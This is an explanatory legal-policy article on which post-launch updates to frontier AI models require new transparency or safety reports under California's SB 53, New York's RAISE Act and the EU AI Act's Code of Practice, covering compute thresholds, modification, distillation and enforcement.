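# Which Updates to a Frontier AI Model Require a New Safety Report

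## The three sets of rules and the reports they require

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a company releases one, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran, the dangers it looked for and the safeguards it added. Companies began writing system cards voluntarily, but California now requires a public report of this kind, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must by law assess and reduce the risks, and those who have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report on that work to a regulator, the AI Office.

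The rules require these reports when a company releases a model or changes one enough to qualify. Companies usually keep changing a model during the months they serve it. They may train it further, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and the report written for its launch can end up describing a version that nobody uses any more. Whether the developer then owes a new report depends on a few short, imprecise phrases in the rules.

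### How developers build and change a model

A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first training run, which can last for months, software adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. One post-training method is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the behavior the developer wants. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of a model's skill at long programming jobs comes from post-training, as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent.

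Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. After releasing a model, a company can keep training it for a few more weeks and then switch its service to a newer checkpoint, possibly without changing the name customers see.

Other changes leave the weights as they are. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. It can add tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. It can let the model use more computing power to work through each answer, which tends to help with hard problems. It can alter the safeguards around the model, such as the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

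Suppose a company launches a model in January and publishes a system card with it. In March it replaces the model with a checkpoint that has had two more months of reinforcement learning on programming. In May it gives the model a browser, in July it triples the thinking time, and in September it relaxes a filter that had been blocking too many harmless biology questions. None of these steps looks much like a launch, but the September product could be far better at breaking into a computer network than the model described in the January card.

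The glossary in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows for many versions of the same model, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Which of them a given rule covers depends on the context. This is a sensible description of how the industry works, but it means that "the model" in a safety report has no fixed meaning, even at the start.

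### The public report in California and New York

California acted first. According to the law blog Alston Privacy, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get some power to check. On this account, the law exists to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use, so out-of-date reports are a serious weakness because their evidence is about an earlier version of the model.

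New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and replaced its text in March 2026 with one modeled on California's law. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, points out how much of the wording New York borrowed. The provisions on public reports match almost word for word.

Both laws bind "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later training. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A chatbot sold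 across the country would meet that condition. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds and how it secures its unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework covers the company's general methods, while a second document, the transparency report, covers an individual model. The developer must publish this report on its website before or when it deploys the model.

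What goes into that report depends on the developer's size. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires seven basic items from every frontier developer:

- the address of its website
- a way for members of the public to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
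- any general restrictions on its use

Everything on this list would fit on one page, and none of it is about how dangerous the model is. An update could make the model much better at designing a pathogen without changing any of these items.

Large developers owe four more things, all in summary form:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators took part
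- whatever else they did to follow the framework for this model

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An update is more likely to make the four summaries outdated than any other part of the report, so a vague rule on which updates require a new report causes most of its problems in the large companies' reports.

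A developer can meet both sets of requirements inside a larger document such as a system card. Companies that already publish system cards therefore have little new paperwork, and the main change is that they can no longer choose to skip one. The documents are for the general public, but developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

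Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The public does not see these summaries. They go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new state office in New York. New York's act exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests.

### New York's preparations

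That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Gilman is deputy director for the RAISE Act, and staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law.

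DIGIT opened its portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Hochul also launched a research center at SUNY Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, that will run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The framework reviews could matter for updates, because a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

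Registration will not reveal much about updates. The disclosure statement the act requires covers the company's names, offices, principal owners and contact people, none of which change with a new checkpoint. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the filed information changes materially. But DIGIT may require further information in the statement, so it has some room to ask about the models themselves.

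On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will enforce the act. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will also work on other AI laws, including those on chatbots and suicide risk. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit. DIGIT handles registration and incident reports, and the attorney general takes violators to court, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James's office was still hiring for the unit at the time.

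The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to publish a required report counts as a violation. The New York State Senate text applies these penalties only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that never posted its seven basic items would be breaking the law, but the state could not fine it under this provision. To penalize a large developer for updating a model without a new report, the attorney general would first have to show that the update was big enough to require one.

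Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law, as John Bailey notes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch reports that it resembles the other two states' laws but adds independent audits.

### The confidential report in the European Union

The EU's rules have two layers. The first, the AI Act, is binding law and requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU's rules cover some models that neither state's rules cover.

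The second set of rules is the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to explain how companies can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported that month that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support and that Meta had refused to sign. CSET thought companies had a strong incentive to sign because regulators would presume that signatories were complying with the act, but the drafters wrote that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act by other means.

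Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which is much more detailed than the American summaries. The company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describe its safeguards and their limits. The report also includes the system prompt, so changing the prompt can make part of the report out of date even if the weights stay the same. Finally, the report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

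The AI Office must have access to all this by the time the model goes on the EU market. The company may redact only what national security law obliges it to. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they publish none for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. CSET argued that this part of the chapter greatly reduces outside scrutiny.

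When a company updates a model, anyone can check its website for a new transparency report, but people outside the company and the AI Office normally can't tell whether an updated Model Report exists.

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule. The delays introduced by the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category,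 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### The trigger phrases

All three sets of rules are clear about a first release. For anything after that, whether a new report is required depends on the wording below. In the two states, it also depends on whether the developer "deploys" the model, which roughly means making it available to outsiders.

| Phrase | Where it applies | What it triggers |
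|---|---|---|
| "new frontier model" | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A public transparency report, before or at deployment |
| "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A public transparency report, before or at deployment |
| "materially undermined" (the case for accepting the model's risks), for example because its capabilities have changed materially | EU Code of Practice | An updated Model Report for the AI Office |

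## When a model is "new", and how training compute is counted

The California and New York laws define "frontier model" but not "new". A new frontier model always needs a transparency report, while a modified version of an existing one needs a report only if the modification is substantial. Companies therefore have a reason to present a release as a version of an older model.

### Adding up to 10^26

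A frontier model must be a foundation model, which is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, this total covers the original training run plus any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

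Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 operations on the original run. For a typical large language model that uses all its weights on every input, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. That approximation appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would use 8×10^25 operations on about 13 trillion tokens. The developer then does two rounds of reinforcement learning:

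| Step | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 8×10^25 | 8×10^25 | No |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 1.5×10^25 | 9.5×10^25 | No |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 1×10^25 | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |

The last round makes up less than a tenth of the total. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, it would take about 23 days. Halfway through, the total is exactly 10^26. The law covers only models whose total exceeds that, so the developer could save a checkpoint there and sell it without being covered. There is no reason to think the model becomes more dangerous at that point.

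*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers use compute because developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models below the same threshold.

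The training compute count leaves out much of what developers do to a model after launch. Connecting the model to a browser, giving it longer to think or relaxing a filter uses almost no training compute, so none of these changes can push it over 10^26 operations.

The state laws don't specify what to include in the total or how accurate it must be. In the example, a 5 percent error could decide whether the law applies. For its own thresholds, the European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, the true value behind a reported 1.05×10^26 could be anywhere from about 7.4×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. The states' transparency reports don't have to include a compute figure, so outsiders can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold. In the EU, a provider that crosses the threshold must give the Commission the figure and explain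 how it made the estimate.

### Crossing the line with a model already on sale

Suppose the developer has been selling the 9.5×10^25 version for months and now wants to move its customers to the 1.05×10^26 version under the same name. In everyday language, this is an update to an old model. The laws' other trigger doesn't apply, because it covers only substantially modified versions of an existing *frontier* model, and the version on sale was not one. If the update isn't a "new frontier model" either, the developer can release its first model above the threshold without a report. It makes more sense to read "new frontier model" as including a model that has newly become a frontier model.

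On that reading, the report is due before or at the switch. The developer does not need one for the earlier months, since it had not yet deployed a frontier model. The release date, one of the report's seven basic items, is still ambiguous because it could refer to the original launch or the switch. If the developer finishes the second round and keeps the resulting model inside the company, no transparency report is due yet.

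For a company that already sells other frontier models, this means one more report. For a company with no others, the whole law now applies, including incident reporting and, for a large developer, the frontier AI framework. Those duties can start well before the total reaches 10^26, because the definition of "frontier developer" also depends on how much compute a company intends to use. A company that planned both rounds of reinforcement learning from the start would be a frontier developer from the first day of the original run, while one that hadn't originally planned the second round would become one later.

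### One model for its whole life in the EU

The European Commission avoided most of these puzzles by defining "model" very broadly. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". (In EU law, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.) This applies both before and after release, and includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. The law firm Orrick, in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), also reads the passage to mean that a provider's later work never creates a new model.

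A new name therefore doesn't make a model new. Taken literally, the rule would let a provider use three times as much compute for later training as for the original run, sell every version under a different number, and still have one model. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Separate rules in the Code of Practice determine whether it must also update its Model Report.

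The EU's extra duties can also apply to a model that isn't "new". If a provider adds 3×10^24 operations to a model that took 8×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. It is still the same model, but the law now presumes that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the extra duties begin at once. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute for as long as the model exists. The model in the state-law example was at eight times the EU threshold before its reinforcement learning began.

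The broad definition can also delay a provider's duties. Older models have a grace period until August 2027, and the Commission applies it to their entire lifecycle. A version released in late 2026 could apparently qualify if the provider built it on a model already on sale in July 2025.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees would probably have to win in court.

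### The one-third rule for outside companies

The Commission applies a different rule to companies other than the original developer. Such a company becomes the provider of a modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 1×10^25, so a startup that adds 1.2×10^25 becomes a provider. If the original developer added the same amount, the Commission would still treat the result as the same model.

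The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes proportionally more compute. It treats the original provider differently from others who modify the model because the original provider already has duties for the model's whole life. But the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the risk.

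Outside companies often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, this gives companies that lack the information a lower limit when they modify the largest models. If the original took 10^26 operations, a company that knows this may use up to 3.3×10^25 before it becomes a provider, which is ten times the limit for a company that can't estimate the figure.

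Few companies are likely to reach either threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects outside modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and those who do need to document only their changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage that risk. It is sometimes unclear who the modifier is, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. Control of the weights is an important factor in deciding this.

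The state laws have no equivalent of the one-third rule. Suppose a company takes another developer's open-weight model, trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, and trains it further with 5×10^25. In the EU, the company becomes a provider because its additional training used about 42 percent as much compute as the original. In California and New York, the modified model is a frontier model because its total compute is 1.7×10^26 operations. But the company that modified it is probably not a frontier developer, since the definition appears to require that the company itself used more than 10^26 operations on the model. If so, no one has to publish a transparency report for the modified version.

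SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), for example by training it on the teacher's answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, which makes distillation hard to handle under any rule that counts operations.

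The first text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million would buy 5×10^24, a twentieth of the main threshold. The text that replaced this one in March 2026 has no clause on distillation.

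California's law excludes foundation models below the compute threshold. An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes to the bill. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

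If a teacher model took 3×10^26 operations to train and its student took 2×10^25, the student is most likely outside both state laws, however capable it is. A regulator could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher, so the teacher's training compute counts too. That argument might work if the developer made the student by cutting down the teacher's own weights, but it is much weaker if the student is a separate network that only learned from the teacher's answers.

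In the EU, the same student is above the 10^25 threshold on its own. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the count but includes the compute the teacher uses to generate training data that isn't public. If the teacher generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

It is less clear whether a student trained with 5×10^24 FLOP is a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and it treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model. That suggests the student shares its teacher's lifecycle and duties. But if a student were always the same model as its teacher, it would be strange to leave the teacher's training out of the student's compute total. A developer could also argue that the student had a large pre-training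 run of its own, which would start a separate lifecycle.

### Siblings, routers and new names

Developers often make several products from one base model. Suppose a developer uses 1.2×10^26 operations to train a base model, then trains one copy further for programming and another for conversation, using 1×10^25 operations on each. The original run counts toward both, so each is a frontier model at 1.3×10^26 operations. The EU would treat them as one model. Under state law, the conversation model could be a new model or a modified version of an existing one.

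It makes more sense to judge whether a model is new by what the developer has already made available to outsiders than by whether its base model already existed. If the developer has never offered the conversation model in any form, that model is new. On a literal reading, the base model is an "existing frontier model", because its training compute was above 10^26 operations before anyone outside the company used it. Both products would then be modified versions of it. Nearly every launch would be a modified version of its own base in the same way, so almost no model would count as new.

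Developers can also merge models trained from the same base by averaging their weights. If a base model takes 8×10^25 operations to train and two copies each get another 1.5×10^25, each copy totals 9.5×10^25, below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. Averaging the copies takes hardly any compute, but the European Commission would count the training behind all the merged weights, which is 1.1×10^26 if the shared base counts once. California's and New York's laws don't mention merging, but if those states counted the same way, a developer could create a frontier model without any further training.

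Some products use a router, which sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. Both state laws define an AI model as a "system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which could describe the whole product. Three models trained with 6×10^25, 4×10^25 and 2×10^25 operations would then total 1.2×10^26, which is over the threshold, though none reaches it alone. The rest of the definitions fit a single trained network better, since a foundation model has to be "trained on a broad data set". On that narrower reading, each model counts separately, and changing the router to send more questions to the strongest one does not create a new model. The EU distinguishes models from the systems that contain them, so under EU rules the product is one system containing several models.

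If a developer trains its model for two more months and releases the result under a higher version number, the EU treats it as the same model. The states' definitions don't depend on names, so a court would have to decide whether the extra training had produced a new model or a modified version of the old one. A developer could also train a model from scratch and put it into service under an old name. If that model is above 10^26, it should count as new in both states. The history of the weights is a better guide than the name to whether a model is new, but customers normally see only the name.

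### California's review of its definitions

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require recommendations on the meaning of "new" or "substantially modified".

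The review could still affect how developers count compute. The California Department of Technology's page for the review includes the counting rule in the definition of "frontier model", so the department could recommend adding distillation or merging to the rule. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Those aims may conflict. For example, a rule that counted the teacher's compute would catch more capable models, but to verify the count, outsiders would have to find out which teacher a developer had used.

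The department took public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the State of California's list of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Any recommendations will go to the legislature, which would have to change the law to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced that power with the annual report, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

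A separate set of recommendations came out on 18 November 2026. Governor Newsom had asked California's Government Operations Agency for advice on strengthening the state's AI safety laws (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The order singled out only one definition for an update, that of a "critical safety incident". The announcement of the results, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), doesn't mention the wording of the reporting triggers. It proposes independent safety testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, which would make it less important whether a release counts as new.

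New York's process is slower but broader. From January 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act, according to the New York State Senate text. The recommendations aren't limited to particular terms, so the office could propose a definition of "new".

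## What "substantially modified" means in California and New York law

California and New York require a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither state defines the phrase. The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines twelve other terms, including "affiliate" and "property", and the New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defines sixteen others.

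Both laws largely leave it to each large frontier developer to write and publish its own test for when a model is "substantially modified". The developer must explain in its frontier AI framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (section 22757.12(a)(6) in California and section 1421(1)(f) in New York).

There is a reasonable case for leaving "substantially modified" undefined. A statutory definition written in 2023 might have focused on the size of the training run and missed most of what reinforcement learning now does. John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) defends mandated transparency in general as a good starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But without a definition, the companies that must report decide, at least at first, when an update requires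 a report.

### What the words cover

In legal writing, "substantial" can mean "considerable" or only "more than trivial". The statute's rule for counting training compute treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as "material modifications", so the drafters evidently saw further training as a way of modifying a model. But they used "substantially" in the reporting rule, and courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. An update can therefore probably be a material modification, and count toward the 10^26 operations, without being substantial enough to need a report.

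Changes that don't alter the model's weights are harder to classify. Neither law mentions new tools, longer thinking time or looser filters in this context. A company could argue that only more training can modify a foundation model, because the definition describes such a model as "trained". The state could answer that a large developer's report must summarize the steps it took under its framework, which include safeguards. If the company removes its biology filter, that summary becomes wrong even though the weights are the same. The company's argument is closer to the definitions, but the state's better fits the purpose of the report.

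The laws also don't specify which earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose a model breaks into 40 percent of the networks in a test, and each of six monthly updates adds 4 percentage points. Each update looks small compared with the previous version, but the sixth breaks into 64 percent of the networks, 24 points more than the model in the original report. "Existing frontier model" could mean either the previous version or the last version that had a report. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could avoid ever writing a new report by releasing its improvements in small updates.

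### From a company's test to a fine

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the test it sets there is binding. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for a breach of either duty, or for failure to publish a required report. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

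A company's framework might promise a new report whenever a version scores at least 10 points higher on a hacking test than the last reported version. If the company releases an update that scores 12 points higher and doesn't publish a report, it has broken its framework and has probably failed to publish a legally required report. If it then tells customers that it has followed its framework, that statement is also a violation unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

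If a court counted all three as separate violations, the company could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Neither statute settles whether one missing report can count as more than one violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to qualify as large, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

If a company's framework promises a new report when its safety team judges that an update significantly changes the model's risks, the attorney general would find it very hard to prove that the company had broken its promise. A precise test therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a bad incentive to be vague. A framework with no test at all would not be a "compliant document", and publishing it would itself be a violation. It is less clear how vague a test can be before it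 also makes the framework noncompliant.

The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that honestly misjudges an update and skips the report. The size of the penalty, however, depends on how severe the violation is.

Customers and competitors can't enforce the reporting rule, because California allows only its attorney general to sue for the penalties and New York's act gives private parties no right to sue. An attorney general has to find out about an update before suing over it. Neither law requires a company to announce that it examined an update and decided it wasn't substantial, so there may be no public record of a skipped report, and most of the evidence that the report was due will be in the company's own test results.

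That evidence could come from employees. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated the act. New York's original act had a whistleblower section, but the March 2026 amendments removed it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

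### Whether the company's test settles the matter

Suppose a company correctly applies its published test and concludes that an update needs no report, but the attorney general disagrees. If the company's test determines what counts as "substantially modified," the state loses, however large the update was. If the term has a meaning independent of the test, the company may have broken the law even though it followed its own framework.

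The company would start with the word "determines", which the statute applies to the developer in direct reference to the reporting duty. This suggests that the Legislature meant to leave the decision to the developer. The Legislature defined twelve other phrases but not "substantially modified", and had companies explain their methods instead. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supports this view. It calls the bill "light-touch" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for companies' plans. The committee repeated the point about standards in September, just before the bill passed.

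The company can also argue that a penalty of up to $1 million would be unfair, because it published its test in advance, nobody objected, and the attorney general had never stated the threshold it is accused of missing.

The state's best argument is that the reporting duty is in a separate subdivision that doesn't refer to the developer's judgment. Other parts of the same section do. Summaries of internal-use risks can follow a schedule "specified by the large frontier developer", and the risk assessments in a transparency report are the ones conducted "pursuant to" the framework. The Legislature could have added similar words to the reporting trigger. Instead, it required a company to describe how it decides whether an update triggers the duty. On this reading, that description doesn't determine whether the company owes a report.

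The same sentence applies to smaller frontier developers, which have no framework and so no test. "Substantially modified" must still mean something for them, and it would be odd if it meant something different for large companies.

The Legislature's findings also help the state. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting, and New York's findings use the same three adjectives. Reporting is hardly standardized if each company sets its own threshold. California's act also provides that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Finally, if a company's test were decisive, the company could promise in its framework to publish new reports only for models with new names, then avoid publishing any for ten years by keeping the same name.

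The state has the stronger argument based on the statutes' text, but a court would probably still give a company's test a lot of weight. A reasonable test that the company published in advance and applied consistently is decent evidence of what "substantially" means in a field where nobody else has defined it. The attorney general would have the strongest case where the test ignored the risk in question, such as when a company has just removed its main safeguard against bioweapons and its test looks only at added training compute. In close cases, the company would probably win or pay only a small penalty.

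### Developers without a framework

A smaller frontier developer must still publish a report with the seven basic items, and it has to apply the undefined phrase "substantially modified." The simplest test is whether the update changes any of those items. An update that adds image output or a dozen languages makes the old report wrong, so a new one is clearly useful. The developer may well also have to publish a report for an update that only makes the model better at hacking, but that report would tell the public almost nothing about the change.

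Penalties in both states apply only to large developers, so a court may never have to decide what "substantially modified" means for a smaller one. Smaller developers matter more for the argument about large developers' tests than for enforcement.

### How the wording changed in 2025

The gap for smaller developers appeared late in the drafting of SB 53. In the version the Assembly committee analyzed in July 2025, only "large developers" had to publish transparency reports, and they also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the framework. Every company that had to report therefore had a test for substantial modification. By the committee's September analysis, lawmakers had split the companies into two tiers and required the smaller ones to publish a short report but not a framework.

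This history gives the companies another argument. The phrase and the test originally appeared together, which suggests that lawmakers expected the test to define the phrase. But courts start with the text that passed, and in that text the phrase also applies to companies without a test.

Other changes weakened the legal test itself. The July version required companies to describe their protocols "in specific detail", while the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. The July version also required companies to explain when a model was "substantially modified enough to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". The final version mentions only disclosures, so companies must still explain in their frameworks when an update needs a new report, but this provision no longer requires them to explain when it needs new assessments. Because the report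 summarizes the assessments a company carried out under its framework, a new report could rely on old results if the framework doesn't call for new assessments after an update.

The July committee also wanted annual outside audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have had to record any instance where a protocol was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". This would have directly addressed the problem of vague tests. Lawmakers had removed the audits by September to meet opponents' concerns.

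Lawmakers also dropped the attorney general's power to issue regulations. That power covered only the definition of a "large developer", so it would not have helped clarify when an updated model counts as "substantially modified".

The July amendments would have capped the penalty at $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A company could have avoided the penalty for a first violation of that kind by fixing the problem, such as by publishing the missing report, within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. A company that knowingly and repeatedly created such risks could have paid up to $10 million per violation. The final law has a single cap of $1 million and no grace period, which makes it more lenient on the worst offenders but potentially harsher on a company that makes an honest mistake about an update.

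The July bill would also have let a developer reuse its earlier explanation of why it deployed a model if the reasons hadn't materially changed, which would have made reports on modest updates easier to write. The final law has no such clause, but it doesn't stop a company from repeating passages that are still true.

### Borrowing a definition from AB 2013

California already defines a very similar phrase in AB 2013. This 2024 law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. It defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

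If courts applied this definition to SB 53, many more updates would need reports. In the earlier example of a model that launches in January and changes four times by September, the extra reinforcement learning, the browser and the longer thinking time would probably all qualify, since each adds new functions to the product or noticeably improves its performance. It is less clear whether the looser biology filter would qualify, although that change may matter most for catastrophic risk.

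There are decent arguments for using AB 2013's definition in SB 53. Courts often read laws on related subjects together, and both of these laws make a duty to publish depend on a substantial modification. The same legislature passed them a year apart, and the official summary at the start of SB 53 describes the AB 2013 duty as existing law, so lawmakers had the phrase in front of them when they voted.

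The arguments against applying AB 2013's definition to SB 53 are stronger. The definition applies only for the purposes of AB 2013. Lawmakers could have used it in SB 53 but didn't, so they may well have wanted something else, and SB 53 has companies give their own explanations instead of providing a definition. AB 2013 also covers systems and services, while SB 53 covers models.

The two laws also have different purposes. A change in training data makes documentation about that data out of date, but a summary of catastrophic risks stays current unless the risks change too. For example, an update that makes a model much better at translating Portuguese materially changes its performance but has little to do with mass casualties.

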